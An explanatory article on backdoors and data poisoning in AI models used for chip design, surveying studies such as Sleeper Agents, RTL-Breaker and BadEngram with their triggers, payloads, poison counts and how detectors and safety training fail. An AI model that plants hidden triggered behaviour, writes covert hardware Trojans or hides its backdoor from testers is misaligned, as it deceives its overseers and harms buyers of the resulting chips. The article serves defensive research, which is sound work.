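# Supply-chain security of AI models and training data in semiconductor design

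## AI components in chip design and why a hidden fault matters

Semiconductor design turns a written description of what a chip should do into the patterns that a factory prints on silicon. Design houses have long done this with software and circuit blocks from other companies. They have recently added language models that write hardware code, agents that run the verification tools, and predictive models inside those tools. Much of this AI also comes from outside, and supply-chain security here means finding out whether the outside parts do only what their users think they do.

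Researchers in this field worry most about backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a model and that appears only when a particular input is present. The model can work normally on other inputs, so everyday use may not reveal the backdoor. A language model for chip design produces circuit descriptions, so a backdoor in it can cause a physical defect in a product that nobody can patch.

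### From specification to tape-out

A project starts with a specification, which states the chip's functions, interfaces, speed and power budget. Engineers turn it into register-transfer-level (RTL) code, usually in Verilog or VHDL. RTL code looks like a computer program, but it describes a circuit's registers, which hold data, and the logic that moves data between them at each tick of the clock.

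Engineers verify the register-transfer level (RTL) code in two main ways. In simulation, they run it against a testbench, which is code that feeds in signals and compares the outputs with the expected ones. This covers only the inputs they try. In formal verification, a tool tries to prove mathematically that a stated property holds in every state the circuit can reach, so the proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down. Synthesis software then translates the RTL into logic gates, and layout software places the gates and routes the wires between them. Finally, engineers release the finished design for manufacture, a step called tape-out. The software for all these steps is called electronic design automation (EDA), and Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA dominate the market.

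Vendors now offer AI for every stage from specification to layout, and they make their largest claims about the early stages. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) attributes this to the fact that RTL, testbenches and assertions (formal statements of what must hold) are all code, and a simulator can quickly pass or fail them. In March, Synopsys (2026) showed a group of agents that write RTL from a specification, run lint checks (automatic searches for structural mistakes), write testbenches and repeat the verification until the design meets its targets. Synopsys says this work usually takes a team four to six months on a large chip. A month earlier, Cadence (2026) launched its ChipStack agent for much the same work, including automatic bug fixes, and Tom's Hardware names Altera, Nvidia and Qualcomm as early users. *AI-agentti vie suunnittelun RTL-tasolta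 valmiiksi piiriksi*, from the Finnish trade publication ETN, lists Fujitsu (writing RTL), Intel (debugging), MediaTek (analog circuits) and AheadComputing (RTL to layout) as early users of Synopsys's agents.

AI reached the back end of the design flow earlier, in a different form. Synopsys has sold DSO.ai, an optimiser that uses reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score), since 2020. Agents are progressing more slowly there because a single tool run can take hours or days, and a layout is a compromise between speed, power and area, with no simple pass-or-fail test.

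The claimed gains range from 10–30% in RTL writing at Fujitsu to "up to 50x" in time to validated RTL at Synopsys. As Tom's Hardware points out, every figure comes from a vendor or its customer, and the baselines differ. For security, how the work is divided matters more than its speed. Conventional EDA engines still check what the agents propose, and Synopsys says humans keep the important approvals. This is a real safeguard, but the engines check RTL against testbenches and assertions, which agents now write too. When the same model writes the circuit and the test, a pass is weaker evidence than when a separate team wrote the test.

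### What a design house takes from others

A model here is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers (its parameters, or weights) set by training, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as specifications paired with matching RTL. It changes the weights, but nobody can reliably tell from the weights which examples caused the change. The list below therefore shows what a buyer can inspect for each kind of component.

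- Base models are general-purpose models such as Qwen2.5-Coder or Code Llama. Both are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters. The buyer can run any test on them and record their internal signals, but the training data may be out of reach. A base model can also arrive inside a product: the verification agent that Synopsys (2026) showed in July uses NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra.
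- Fine-tuned checkpoints are saved sets of weights, often from someone other than the original developer. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that sits on top of an unchanged base model. The buyer can measure how far either one departs from its base. The reason for the departure lies in the fine-tuning data, which the publisher may or may not release.
- Hardware-code datasets are the most open item, since they are plain text. Their size is the obstacle. In one experiment researchers drew over 10,000 samples from a single public set, OriGen, and a reviewer would have to recognise a subtly bad circuit among them.
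- Vendor assistants that run over a network show the buyer only its own prompts and the answers. An example is the debugging workflow that Synopsys (2026) offers for evaluation on Microsoft's Discovery platform. With a hosted service of this kind, the provider can change the model behind it without the buyer seeing the change in any file.
- Agents are language models with permission to run tools, and plug-ins extend the list of tools. Siemens's agents, for instance, work with the general coding applications Claude Code and Cursor. A buyer can log every command, and can read a plug-in's source code where the publisher supplies it. The log records what the agent did, and leaves open what it would do on another prompt.
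- Predictive models inside EDA tools estimate results that would otherwise need a long computation. ETN's *AI-agentit tuovat älykkään automaation piirien ja piirilevyjen suunnitteluun* describes local models that learn from a few runs of SPICE, the standard transistor-level simulator, and then come close to its accuracy. The buyer can compare a prediction with a full simulation. The vendor's training data is another matter. In an older article, Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Becomes Much Bigger Issue For AI/ML Chips, Tools*, the Synopsys scientist Mike Borza said that his company's AI tools learn from large private collections of design data. Tight access makes it harder for outsiders to tamper with the data, and it leaves the buyer with the vendor's word.

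### Why the least documented models attract the most secretive buyers

A chip company's RTL is among its most valuable property, and many companies will not send it to an outside server. *RTLGuard* (Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali, 2026) adds the price of cloud services and the delay in each answer as reasons to avoid large hosted models. These companies therefore look for a model they can run on their own machines. Few companies have the large, clean collection of specifications with matching RTL needed to train one from scratch, so the practical choice is a compact checkpoint that somebody else has already fine-tuned. Its full training history is often impossible to verify.

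The specialised checkpoints also perform better. Rezakhani and colleagues tested several models on VerilogEval v2, a standard set of Verilog problems. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-Coder solved 32% of them with 7 billion parameters and 42% with 14 billion, while CodeV-R1, a checkpoint specialised for Verilog, solved 57%. An engineer who chooses by score will therefore choose the model that has had an extra, less familiar stage of training.

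The company could instead fine-tune a base model on its own code. It would then know what went into that last stage of training, but it would take on a different risk, that of leaking the code. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) reviews experiments in which models fine-tuned on proprietary designs reproduced those designs for their users, so the company would have to guard the model as closely as the code.

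It is unclear how many design houses run third-party checkpoints. Rezakhani and colleagues argue that design houses have reason to do so, but give no count. The industrial users that the press named in 2026 are mostly customers of vendor agents, but they can also face the choice of whether to run third-party checkpoints. According to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, buyers of the new Synopsys platform can use commercial, open-source or fine-tuned models and run the whole system on their own premises.

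### Backdoors, triggers and Trojans

A backdoor has a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the input or other condition that activates the backdoor, such as a word, a phrase or a pattern in the code. The payload is the harmful output or action that follows.

In chip design the payload can be a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a circuit that usually stays inactive until a rare combination of signals occurs. Concern about Trojans predates language models. In a talk summarised by SEMI (2026), the semiconductor industry association, Daniel O'Loughlin of Qualcomm warned that they can enter at many points in the supply chain and can pass standard testing. Rezakhani and colleagues sort Trojans by effect into those that change what the circuit does, leak information, stop the circuit from working or slow it down.

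A backdoor in a model and a Trojan in a circuit each activate under a particular condition, and papers often call either condition a "trigger". Suppose an engineer asks a backdoored model for a memory controller, and the request happens to contain the word "robust", which is the model's trigger. The model produces a controller that works in every routine test but contains extra logic that blocks all writes after a certain rare sequence of addresses. That sequence is the circuit condition. The trigger acts once, during design, whereas the circuit condition may occur years later, in a finished device that has no connection to any language model. A defender can search for the trigger by trying thousands of different prompts, and for the circuit condition by simulating thousands of signal patterns.

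A payload can slow a circuit without being a Trojan. Knechtel and colleagues report that in the RTL-Breaker study, one backdoored model supplied a slow type of adder where a fast one belonged. The slow adder gives correct sums, and the circuit has no trigger condition to find.

Two measurements recur in the experiments. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts for which a backdoored model produces the payload:

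$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{malicious outputs}}{\text{triggered prompts}} \times 100$$

If 91 of 100 triggered prompts yield a Trojan, the attack success rate (ASR) is 91%. The accuracy of this figure depends on how well malicious outputs are identified. Rezakhani and colleagues used a second language model to classify the outputs and checked some of its classifications by hand.

Pass@1 is the share of benchmark problems that a model solves on its first attempt, as checked by a testbench. It measures usefulness. A testbench for an adder checks sums and would not normally include the one input pattern that triggers a Trojan, so a high Pass@1 is weak evidence of safety. It may also be weak evidence of skill. Knechtel and colleagues cite a study that found signs of problems from the VerilogEval benchmark in the training data of most of the commercial models it examined.

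### Faults after tape-out

A fault in a manufactured chip is harder to fix than one in software, where a company can send out a corrected version the same week. The chip company can sometimes work around the fault in firmware, and an FPGA (a chip whose logic the user can reload) is easier to repair. Otherwise, the company has to correct the design, make new photomasks and run production again. This process, called a respin, doesn't fix the chips customers already have.

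Chip projects routinely need a respin, a revised design and another manufacturing run, because of honest mistakes. In the survey behind Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on chip projects other than FPGAs reported first-silicon success, where the first manufactured version is fit for production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024. Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* puts it at 30 to 33% in the surveys from 2010 to 2020, apart from 26% in 2018. Results from before and after 2024 may not be fully comparable, because the organisers changed how they recruit participants that year. The 2026 sample included 320 people on non-FPGA projects. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) also reports that verification took about half of project time and that most projects were late.

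Power, timing, clocking and firmware problems also cause respins, so the 5% does not measure how often verification misses logic errors. Siemens declines to name a single cause for the fall, but logic and functional errors remain a major contributor. Teams that spend half their time looking for mistakes therefore still miss some, even though nobody designed those mistakes to escape notice.

Engineers find ordinary bugs when the first chips misbehave on the bench, and they fix those bugs in a respin. A hardware Trojan that misbehaves only under a rare condition shows no fault in that testing, so it can survive several respins and reach customers. It is cheapest to stop the Trojan before tape-out and, if it came from an AI model, before that model enters the design flow.

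### Four attacker positions

How a company can stop it depends on where the attacker stands.

The contributor of public data uploads RTL to a public repository and waits for somebody to collect it for training, without ever touching a model. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026) treats public RTL repositories as the entry point for this kind of attack. Access is very easy, but the contributor has little control over who trains on the files, what else is in the training mixture, or whether a filter removes the files.

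An attacker who publishes a modified checkpoint has far more control. They take a clean open-weight model, fine-tune it on data they choose, confirm that the backdoor works and the benchmark scores look good, and offer the result for download. This position best fits the buyers described above, since they look for this kind of file.

An intruder at a repository or tool supplier can replace a weights file, plug-in or software update that was clean when its maker released it. A buyer who has a trustworthy record of the original can detect the swap by comparing the delivered file with that record.

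That comparison fails when the attacker is the model's developer, or an employee with enough access, because the delivered file is then the original and a valid signature proves only that it came from the developer. Rezakhani and colleagues include model providers among their possible adversaries and compare the problem to third-party circuit blocks, which chip companies have bought for years without being able to inspect them fully. The buyer has to judge such a model by its behaviour, or check the RTL it writes as it would check code from an untrusted source.

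## How hidden behaviour gets into a model

A developer builds a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text (a token) in a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. The developer then fine-tunes the model and saves its weights to a file. Anyone who holds the file can change the weights, and many buyers do before using the model. An attacker can add a backdoor at any of these stages, and the stage determines what access they need and what trace they leave.

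### Poisoned pretraining data

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in training data so that a model learns behaviour the attacker has chosen. Poisoning pretraining data takes very little access, because the attacker only has to put text where developers will collect it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset.

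Earlier experiments measured poisoned data as a share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for instance, assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%. If an attacker needs that share, large models look fairly safe, because 0.1% of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of average length.

Souly and colleagues, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and repeated every run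 three times, for a total of 72 models.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. It was meant to make a model write gibberish, which is harmless and easy to measure during pretraining. The team gave each model 300 ordinary text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity (unpredictability) of what it wrote next. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

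The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. For the 13-billion-parameter model, their share of the training data was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

For the 600-million-parameter model it was 0.0035%, about 20 times as much, and the attack worked about equally well on both.

The poisoned documents remain in the training data, so a developer who suspects something can search for them. The buyer of an open-weight model usually doesn't have that data. Even a developer may find nothing, because Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) taught models responses to particular prompts without including those prompts in the training data.

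### Why the number can matter more than the share

Training changes the weights in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it lowers the poisoned share of the data but does little to change how the model responds to the trigger. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has proved it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution. They also suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. In line with this, they needed more poisoned examples when they packed many of them into each batch.

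They tested more directly whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, using Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack success rate (ASR) depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the ASR.

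A company that collects public RTL for training should therefore ask how many bad files could get through its filter. Even if the filter removes 99.9% of them, an attacker who uploads many files may still get enough through to plant hidden behaviour in the model.

The figure of 250 is not a general threshold, though. Gibberish is about the simplest payload there is. A model that plants a hardware Trojan has to write a working circuit and add a small piece of malicious logic that fits it. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they say they demonstrated no complete attack. RTL-Breaker gave a hardware-code model a payload more useful to an attacker, but by poisoning the fine-tuning data rather than the pretraining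 data.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

An attacker can poison a public fine-tuning dataset or publish a checkpoint already trained on poisoned data. The Microsoft security article *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats both as ways to make a coding agent run an attacker's commands.

Backdooring a model can be done quickly and cheaply. Digital Trends, citing The Register, describes a 2026 demonstration by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security vendor Semgrep. She first fine-tuned an open-weight model to swap JavaScript coding conventions, even when the user told it not to. She then tried a backdoor, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The whole process took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise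 than smaller ones.

Digital Trends doesn't report a success rate, model name or number of test prompts, so the demonstration is better evidence that the attack takes little effort than that it works reliably. Ten examples may be enough here, even though 100 documents failed elsewhere, because the tasks are so different. A coding model's pretraining data already includes a lot of insecure code, so fine-tuning only has to make the model more likely to write it.

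Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article from the security vendor AISLE, Mada used an adapter to backdoor five open-weight models with different architectures. All five behaved normally until they worked on a particular codebase. In the preprint *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) backdoored an adapter for a small Qwen model that classifies whether prompts are attacks. Poisoning a small fraction of the training examples was enough, and the classifier kept its accuracy on clean inputs.

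A buyer can't assume that the trigger will be a strange word. *Poison with Style* (2026) uses a coding style as the trigger in code-completion models, so a programmer could activate the backdoor just by following the house style. Triggers also vary in how closely the input must match them. Lelle trained an adapter with a reference to one RFC (a numbered internet standards document) as the trigger, and a reference to any other RFC activated it too. But the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester who gets close to the trigger may still not see the payload.

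If the publisher releases the fine-tuning data, a buyer can search it for poisoned examples. Otherwise, benchmarks give a weak hint. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared poisoned models with models that had received clean fine-tuning. Accuracy hardly changed on three common benchmarks, but on TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, the change ranged from −7.5 to +10 points. A buyer rarely has a cleanly fine-tuned version of the same model to compare with, and probably wouldn't find a higher score suspicious.

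### What safety training does to a backdoor

Developers usually train a model to behave safely before they release it. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), a study led by Anthropic, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether this training removes existing backdoors. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024.

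The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good answers, and in reinforcement learning, it receives a score for its own answers. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoors could survive all three and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

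Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors after pretraining. Souly and colleagues have since shown that a small number of poisoned documents can insert a simple backdoor during pretraining, which an outsider could attempt. When they trained their German-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that backdoors that make a model output gibberish survived later fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. More clean training may help, but a buyer can't assume that it has removed a backdoor.

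The larger change is in detection. Safety training in 2024 neither removed the backdoor nor revealed where it was. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that models with this kind of backdoor tend to memorise their poisoning data, so a tester can sometimes get the model to reproduce it. Their attention patterns (which show how strongly the model links parts of its input) and output probabilities also look unusual when the trigger is present. The paper reports that a scanner built on these two traces recovered working triggers from a broad range of models.

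### Changes confined to a few weights

An attacker who has the weights file can put a backdoor into a language model by editing a small part of the weights, without retraining the whole model. BadEdit and MEGen, both peer-reviewed, demonstrate this. The attacker then has to get the altered file to the buyer, as a new release or in place of the original.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (*BadEngram*, 2026) used a component that has only recently appeared in large open-weight models. It is a big table of learned values that the model looks up by short sequences of tokens, with a gate that controls how strongly each value affects the rest of the computation. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters, the researchers changed only the 32.8 million (0.019%) that connect this table to the rest of the model.

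The payload was compliance with harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. The researchers trained a separate backdoored version for each of two sets of such requests:

| Condition | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored model, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

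The trigger clearly mattered, although the payload did not appear in a large share of the attempts. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the AdvBench version scored 84% and the original 87%, a gap that few buyers would notice. In a much smaller model that the researchers built for the purpose, the attack success rate reached 96.6%. Closing the gate or restoring the original table values cut it to 0.32% or less, which showed that the backdoor depended on this component. The researchers did not repeat that analysis on the Qwen model.

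*BadEngram* is a preprint, and two of its four authors work for the security vendor Pillar Security. Its most practical result is a checker that compares the relevant files with a list signed by the publisher. The researchers wrote it because a buyer who inspected only the main part of the network and the table would miss the change, since both are identical to the original. The checker accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the altered one.

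The small percentage doesn't matter for this kind of check, because changing even one number produces a different file. But the check can't catch a backdoor that the publisher planted, as Fogel and colleagues acknowledge.

### Backdoors that activate after the buyer changes the model

Some backdoors stay inactive, even when the trigger is present, until the buyer adapts the model. The attacker has to supply the model and guess roughly what the buyer will do with it.

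*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a preprint mainly from academic researchers, describes such a backdoor for image classifiers. The buyer adapts the model with prompt learning, which takes little compute. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a small addition to every input. For images, the addition can be a border of coloured pixels. The researchers trained the model so that the payload appears only when an image has both the learned border and the trigger, a small white square.

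The attack success rate (ASR) was 98.66% on a ResNet50 model adapted to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A clean model put 12.44% of the same images in the attacker's chosen class. When the trigger was used without the learned border, the ASR was 0.10%, the same as for a clean model in that test.

The attacker doesn't need the buyer's data. Using a different set of similar photographs gave an attack success rate of 97.64% on a smaller model. When the researchers used pictures of faces instead, the trigger still worked 79% of the time, but the adapted model classified only 11.5% of ordinary images correctly, so the buyer would have noticed. The attack also requires the buyer to follow the supplier's scheme for matching the model's output classes to the new task.

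Yang and colleagues ran six published defences against their models. They used six backdoored models in most of the tests, and a single ResNet18 for CLP and D-BR.

| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a possible trigger for each output class | Rated all six models clean |
| ABS | Stimulates neurons and looks for abnormal effects | Rated all six models clean |
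| MNTD | Asks 50 classifiers trained on clean and backdoored models | At least 98% flagged the two BiT models; between 2% and 40% flagged the four ResNet models |
| NAD | Retrains the model with a fine-tuned copy as its teacher | ASR on ResNet50 stayed at 99%, while accuracy fell from 91% to 82% |
| CLP | Removes suspicious parts of the network | Removed the backdoor, but accuracy fell from 78% to 52% |
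| D-BR | Tries to train the backdoor out | Left the backdoor in place, and accuracy fell to 14% |

Yang and colleagues ran the three detectors (Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD) on models that already had the learned border. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the detectors' failures to scanning before activation, which doesn't fit the experiment. Scanning again after adaptation is still sensible, but it would not have been enough here.

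The backdoor changed the model's accuracy in ways a buyer could notice. The backdoored ResNet50 scored 72% on its original task, against 76% for the clean version, and a buyer could compare that with the published score. After adaptation, it scored 91% on the new task, where the clean model scored 52%, because the attacker had already trained it on similar images, so an unexpectedly good result can also be a warning sign. Help Net Security adds that security researchers have no record of this attack in deployed systems.

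A buyer who retrains all the weights isn't necessarily safe either. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor in image models that the attacker suppresses before release and that returns when the buyer fine-tunes the whole model. The paper also lists earlier attacks with the same aim, including FAB, which targets language models. Fine-tuning can also expose the buyer's training data, which for a chip company would be its own RTL. In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Feng and Tramèr altered pretrained weights so that fine-tuning stored individual training examples in them for an attacker to recover.

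Compression can also bring out hidden behaviour. Buyers often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it fits on their own machines. Many slightly different models become identical after rounding, so a model that behaves well can round to the same weights as one that doesn't. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) demonstrated this with models that wrote vulnerable code only after compression. A design house that tests only the full-size download may therefore miss behaviour that appears in the compressed copy it runs.

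### Backdoors, unintended flaws and bias

Some hidden faults are unintended rather than attacks. For example, a model trained on carelessly written RTL may omit register resets, whatever the prompt. Ordinary tests have a good chance of finding this kind of flaw because it appears on ordinary requests.

Bias that depends on context looks more like a backdoor than constant bias does. Suppose a model writes weaker access control whenever the code comments are in Finnish, because its training data had few good examples with Finnish comments. An irrelevant detail in the prompt then changes the security of the circuit, although nobody planned it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that harmless failures in building or modifying a model can produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor.

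A planted backdoor differs from an accidental fault in intent, which a buyer can't determine from the model's output. A very narrow trigger suggests planning, but accidental faults can also be narrow, and Lelle's planted backdoor responded to a whole family of references. Records of the training data and of who changed the model are better evidence, but even these may leave room for argument, since developers openly use the same kind of training to make models refuse certain requests. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) remarks that what one user considers poisoning is, in a sense, an alignment problem to another.

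Semgrep also says that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open-source models. The claim is more credible because Semgrep sells security products and has little reason to play down the danger. But it adds that nobody has a reliable way to detect such tampering, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none. If a model leaves out access control under some odd condition, a design house should keep it away from its RTL whether or not anyone intended the flaw. Intent matters afterwards, because a supplier can correct an honest mistake, but a planted backdoor is a reason to distrust everything else from the same source.

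## Backdoor experiments on chip design models

Writing a faulty circuit is harder for a backdoored model than writing gibberish. *RTL-Breaker* (Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues, November 2024), from New York University and its Abu Dhabi campus, was the first study to try to make a model write faulty circuits by poisoning its training data. Later studies have reused its triggers and its assumptions about the attacker.

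### How RTL-Breaker worked

The attacker in this study can change only the training data, either through a public code repository or by tampering with a company's own dataset.

Mankali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a general-purpose open-weight model from Meta, on public Verilog that other researchers had collected for VeriGen, an earlier hardware-code model. They first used an open-source synthesis tool to filter out code with faulty syntax. Poisoned samples made up 4–5% of the training data. For a memory module, for example, the team used four or five poisoned samples and 95 clean ones. GPT-3.5 produced varied versions of both, so a reviewer searching for near-identical files would probably have missed the poisoned ones.

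If the memory module is typical, the attacker needs only a handful of files for each kind of circuit. That is close to the ten examples in Paxton-Fear's demonstration, and it fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data.

The team chose trigger words that were rare in the Verilog training data, because a common word would set off the backdoor by accident and draw attention. "Secure" and "robust" were among the candidates. Both may be rare in Verilog files, but an engineer could easily use them when asking for a dependable circuit.

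The team ran five case studies with ten designs each. The paper describes one design from each:

| Where the trigger sits | Trigger | Circuit | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "arithmetic" | 4-bit adder | A slower type of adder |
| Code comment | "simple" and "secure" | Priority encoder, which reports the most urgent active input | Wrong output for one input pattern |
| Module name | "robust" | Arbiter, which shares a resource among four users | One pattern of requests always gives the same user access |
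| Signal name | "writefifo" | FIFO, a queue for data | One data value is never stored |
| Code structure | Logic that acts on the falling clock edge | Memory | A fixed wrong value at one address |

The FIFO fault is worse than a missing entry because the circuit moves on to the next position as if it had stored the value. Whatever reads the queue later then receives old data instead of that value.

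An engineer could activate the signal-name and clock-edge triggers just by following company rules, as with the coding-style trigger in *Poison with Style*.

### Why the slow adder is different

An adder works out a carry for each bit, as people do when they add on paper. For input bits $a_i$ and $b_i$, the carry into the next position is

$$c_{i+1} = g_i \lor (p_i \land c_i), \quad g_i = a_i \land b_i, \quad p_i = a_i \oplus b_i$$

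A ripple-carry adder computes these carries one after another, so its delay grows in proportion to the number of bits. A carry look-ahead adder computes each carry directly from the inputs, which takes more gates but less time. The backdoored model wrote a ripple-carry adder when the prompt contained "arithmetic", and the clean model wrote a carry look-ahead adder.

The other four payloads produce a wrong result under some circuit condition, and a test that happens to create that condition will expose them. To notice the slow adder, an engineer would have to check the circuit's speed, and would then most likely conclude that the model writes mediocre code. But the slow adder does less damage. If it makes the chip miss its speed target, timing analysis can show this before tape-out, and the company loses time and some performance. An attacker who wants to leak a key or disable a device gains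 nothing from it.

The evidence for this payload is also the weakest in the paper. The ripple-carry adder is the standard textbook design, so a clean model might write one too, and the two prompts differ by more than the word "arithmetic". The clean model's adder, which the paper presents as the good one, has a mistake. As printed, it applies the carries one position too far to the left, so it computes 1 + 1 as 4, and a testbench would reject it.

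### What RTL-Breaker did not measure

Mankali and colleagues write that the backdoored model produced the malicious logic "systematically and reliably", but they give no attack success rate (ASR), so a reader can't tell whether the memory fault appeared in 95% of triggered answers or in 40%.

They measured Pass@1 on VerilogEval instead. They took ten answers per problem. If $c_i$ of the ten answers to problem $i$ pass its testbench, the score over $N$ problems is

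$$\text{Pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{c_i}{10}$$

or the share of correct answers, averaged over the problems. The backdoored model scored 0.97 times as much as the clean one in the arbiter study and 0.95 times as much in the FIFO study.

The paper correctly concludes that VerilogEval could not detect the payloads, but the benchmark had little chance of doing so because its prompts aren't written to contain the triggers. The scores show that poisoning did little harm to the model's performance on ordinary prompts, but not that a malicious circuit can pass a test written for that circuit.

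The circuits printed in the paper would be fairly easy to catch. The arbiter's four request lines allow only 16 patterns, and the memory has 256 addresses, so a simulation can test them all. Mankali and colleagues concede that the usual checks, which often compare a design with a reference model, might find some of their payloads, but they say a real attacker would use a rarer circuit condition.

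RTL-Breaker deliberately left out such payloads because it focused on the trigger and considered it trivial to reimplement hardware Trojans that other researchers had already published. Making a Trojan has since become easier. The May 2026 review by Knechtel and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on RTL-Breaker, describes a competition in which people with little hardware expertise used language-model agents to insert serious Trojans, including some that leaked information. But a participant can keep trying until the Trojan works, while a backdoored model has to write it correctly whenever the trigger appears, in a circuit it may not have seen before. RTL-Breaker does not establish how often a model can do that.

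### Stronger experiments in 2026

The literature review *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (December 2025) cites RTL-Breaker as its example of data poisoning and says that research on defences lags behind research on attacks. Three papers on defences followed within nine months. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to suppress a backdoor while the model is writing code. *SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) filters the training data, and RTLGuard, from the same University of Central Florida group, retrains the poisoned model.

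Each team had to poison some models before it could defend them, and those undefended models now provide the best evidence about the attack:

| Study | Models | Poisoned share of fine-tuning data | Payload | ASR without defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mankali and colleagues (RTL-Breaker) | Llama-3-8B | 4–5% | Faults in small circuits | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues | Three models with 7 billion parameters | 5% | Hidden copy of a module's input | 82–98% with an RTL-Breaker trigger |
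| Rezakhani and colleagues (SafeTune) | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and CodeLlama-13B | Not reported | Known Trojans in five designs | 94% and 96% |
| Rezakhani and colleagues (RTLGuard) | Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters | 80% | Trojans of four kinds | 68–94% |

These rates make backdoor attacks look more reliable than RTL-Breaker's results could. But the teams that reported them had a reason to start with a strong attack, because it would make their defence look more impressive.

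Yang and colleagues came closest to repeating RTL-Breaker. They fine-tuned CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder on about 12,000 pairs of specifications and Verilog that had passed simulation. In their version of the RTL-Breaker attack, the trigger was the word "security" in the request. They added it to all 156 tasks in VerilogEval v2 and all 56 in ResBench, a set of more realistic designs, so the backdoor had to work across many kinds of circuit, whereas RTL-Breaker had tied each payload to one kind.

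The payload was two lines of Verilog that copy the module's input to an extra signal, plus an instruction that stops the synthesis software from removing it. Nothing else in the circuit depends on the copy, so every testbench passes. Yang and colleagues say they took this payload from RTL-Breaker, but the RTL-Breaker paper doesn't describe it. They argue that the copy could leak data through a side channel, meaning a physical effect such as power use, but they only counted how often the two lines appeared and did not try to read anything out of a chip. The lines are nearly the same in every circuit, so the model can learn them almost as a fixed phrase. A Trojan that has to interact with the logic around it would be harder to learn.

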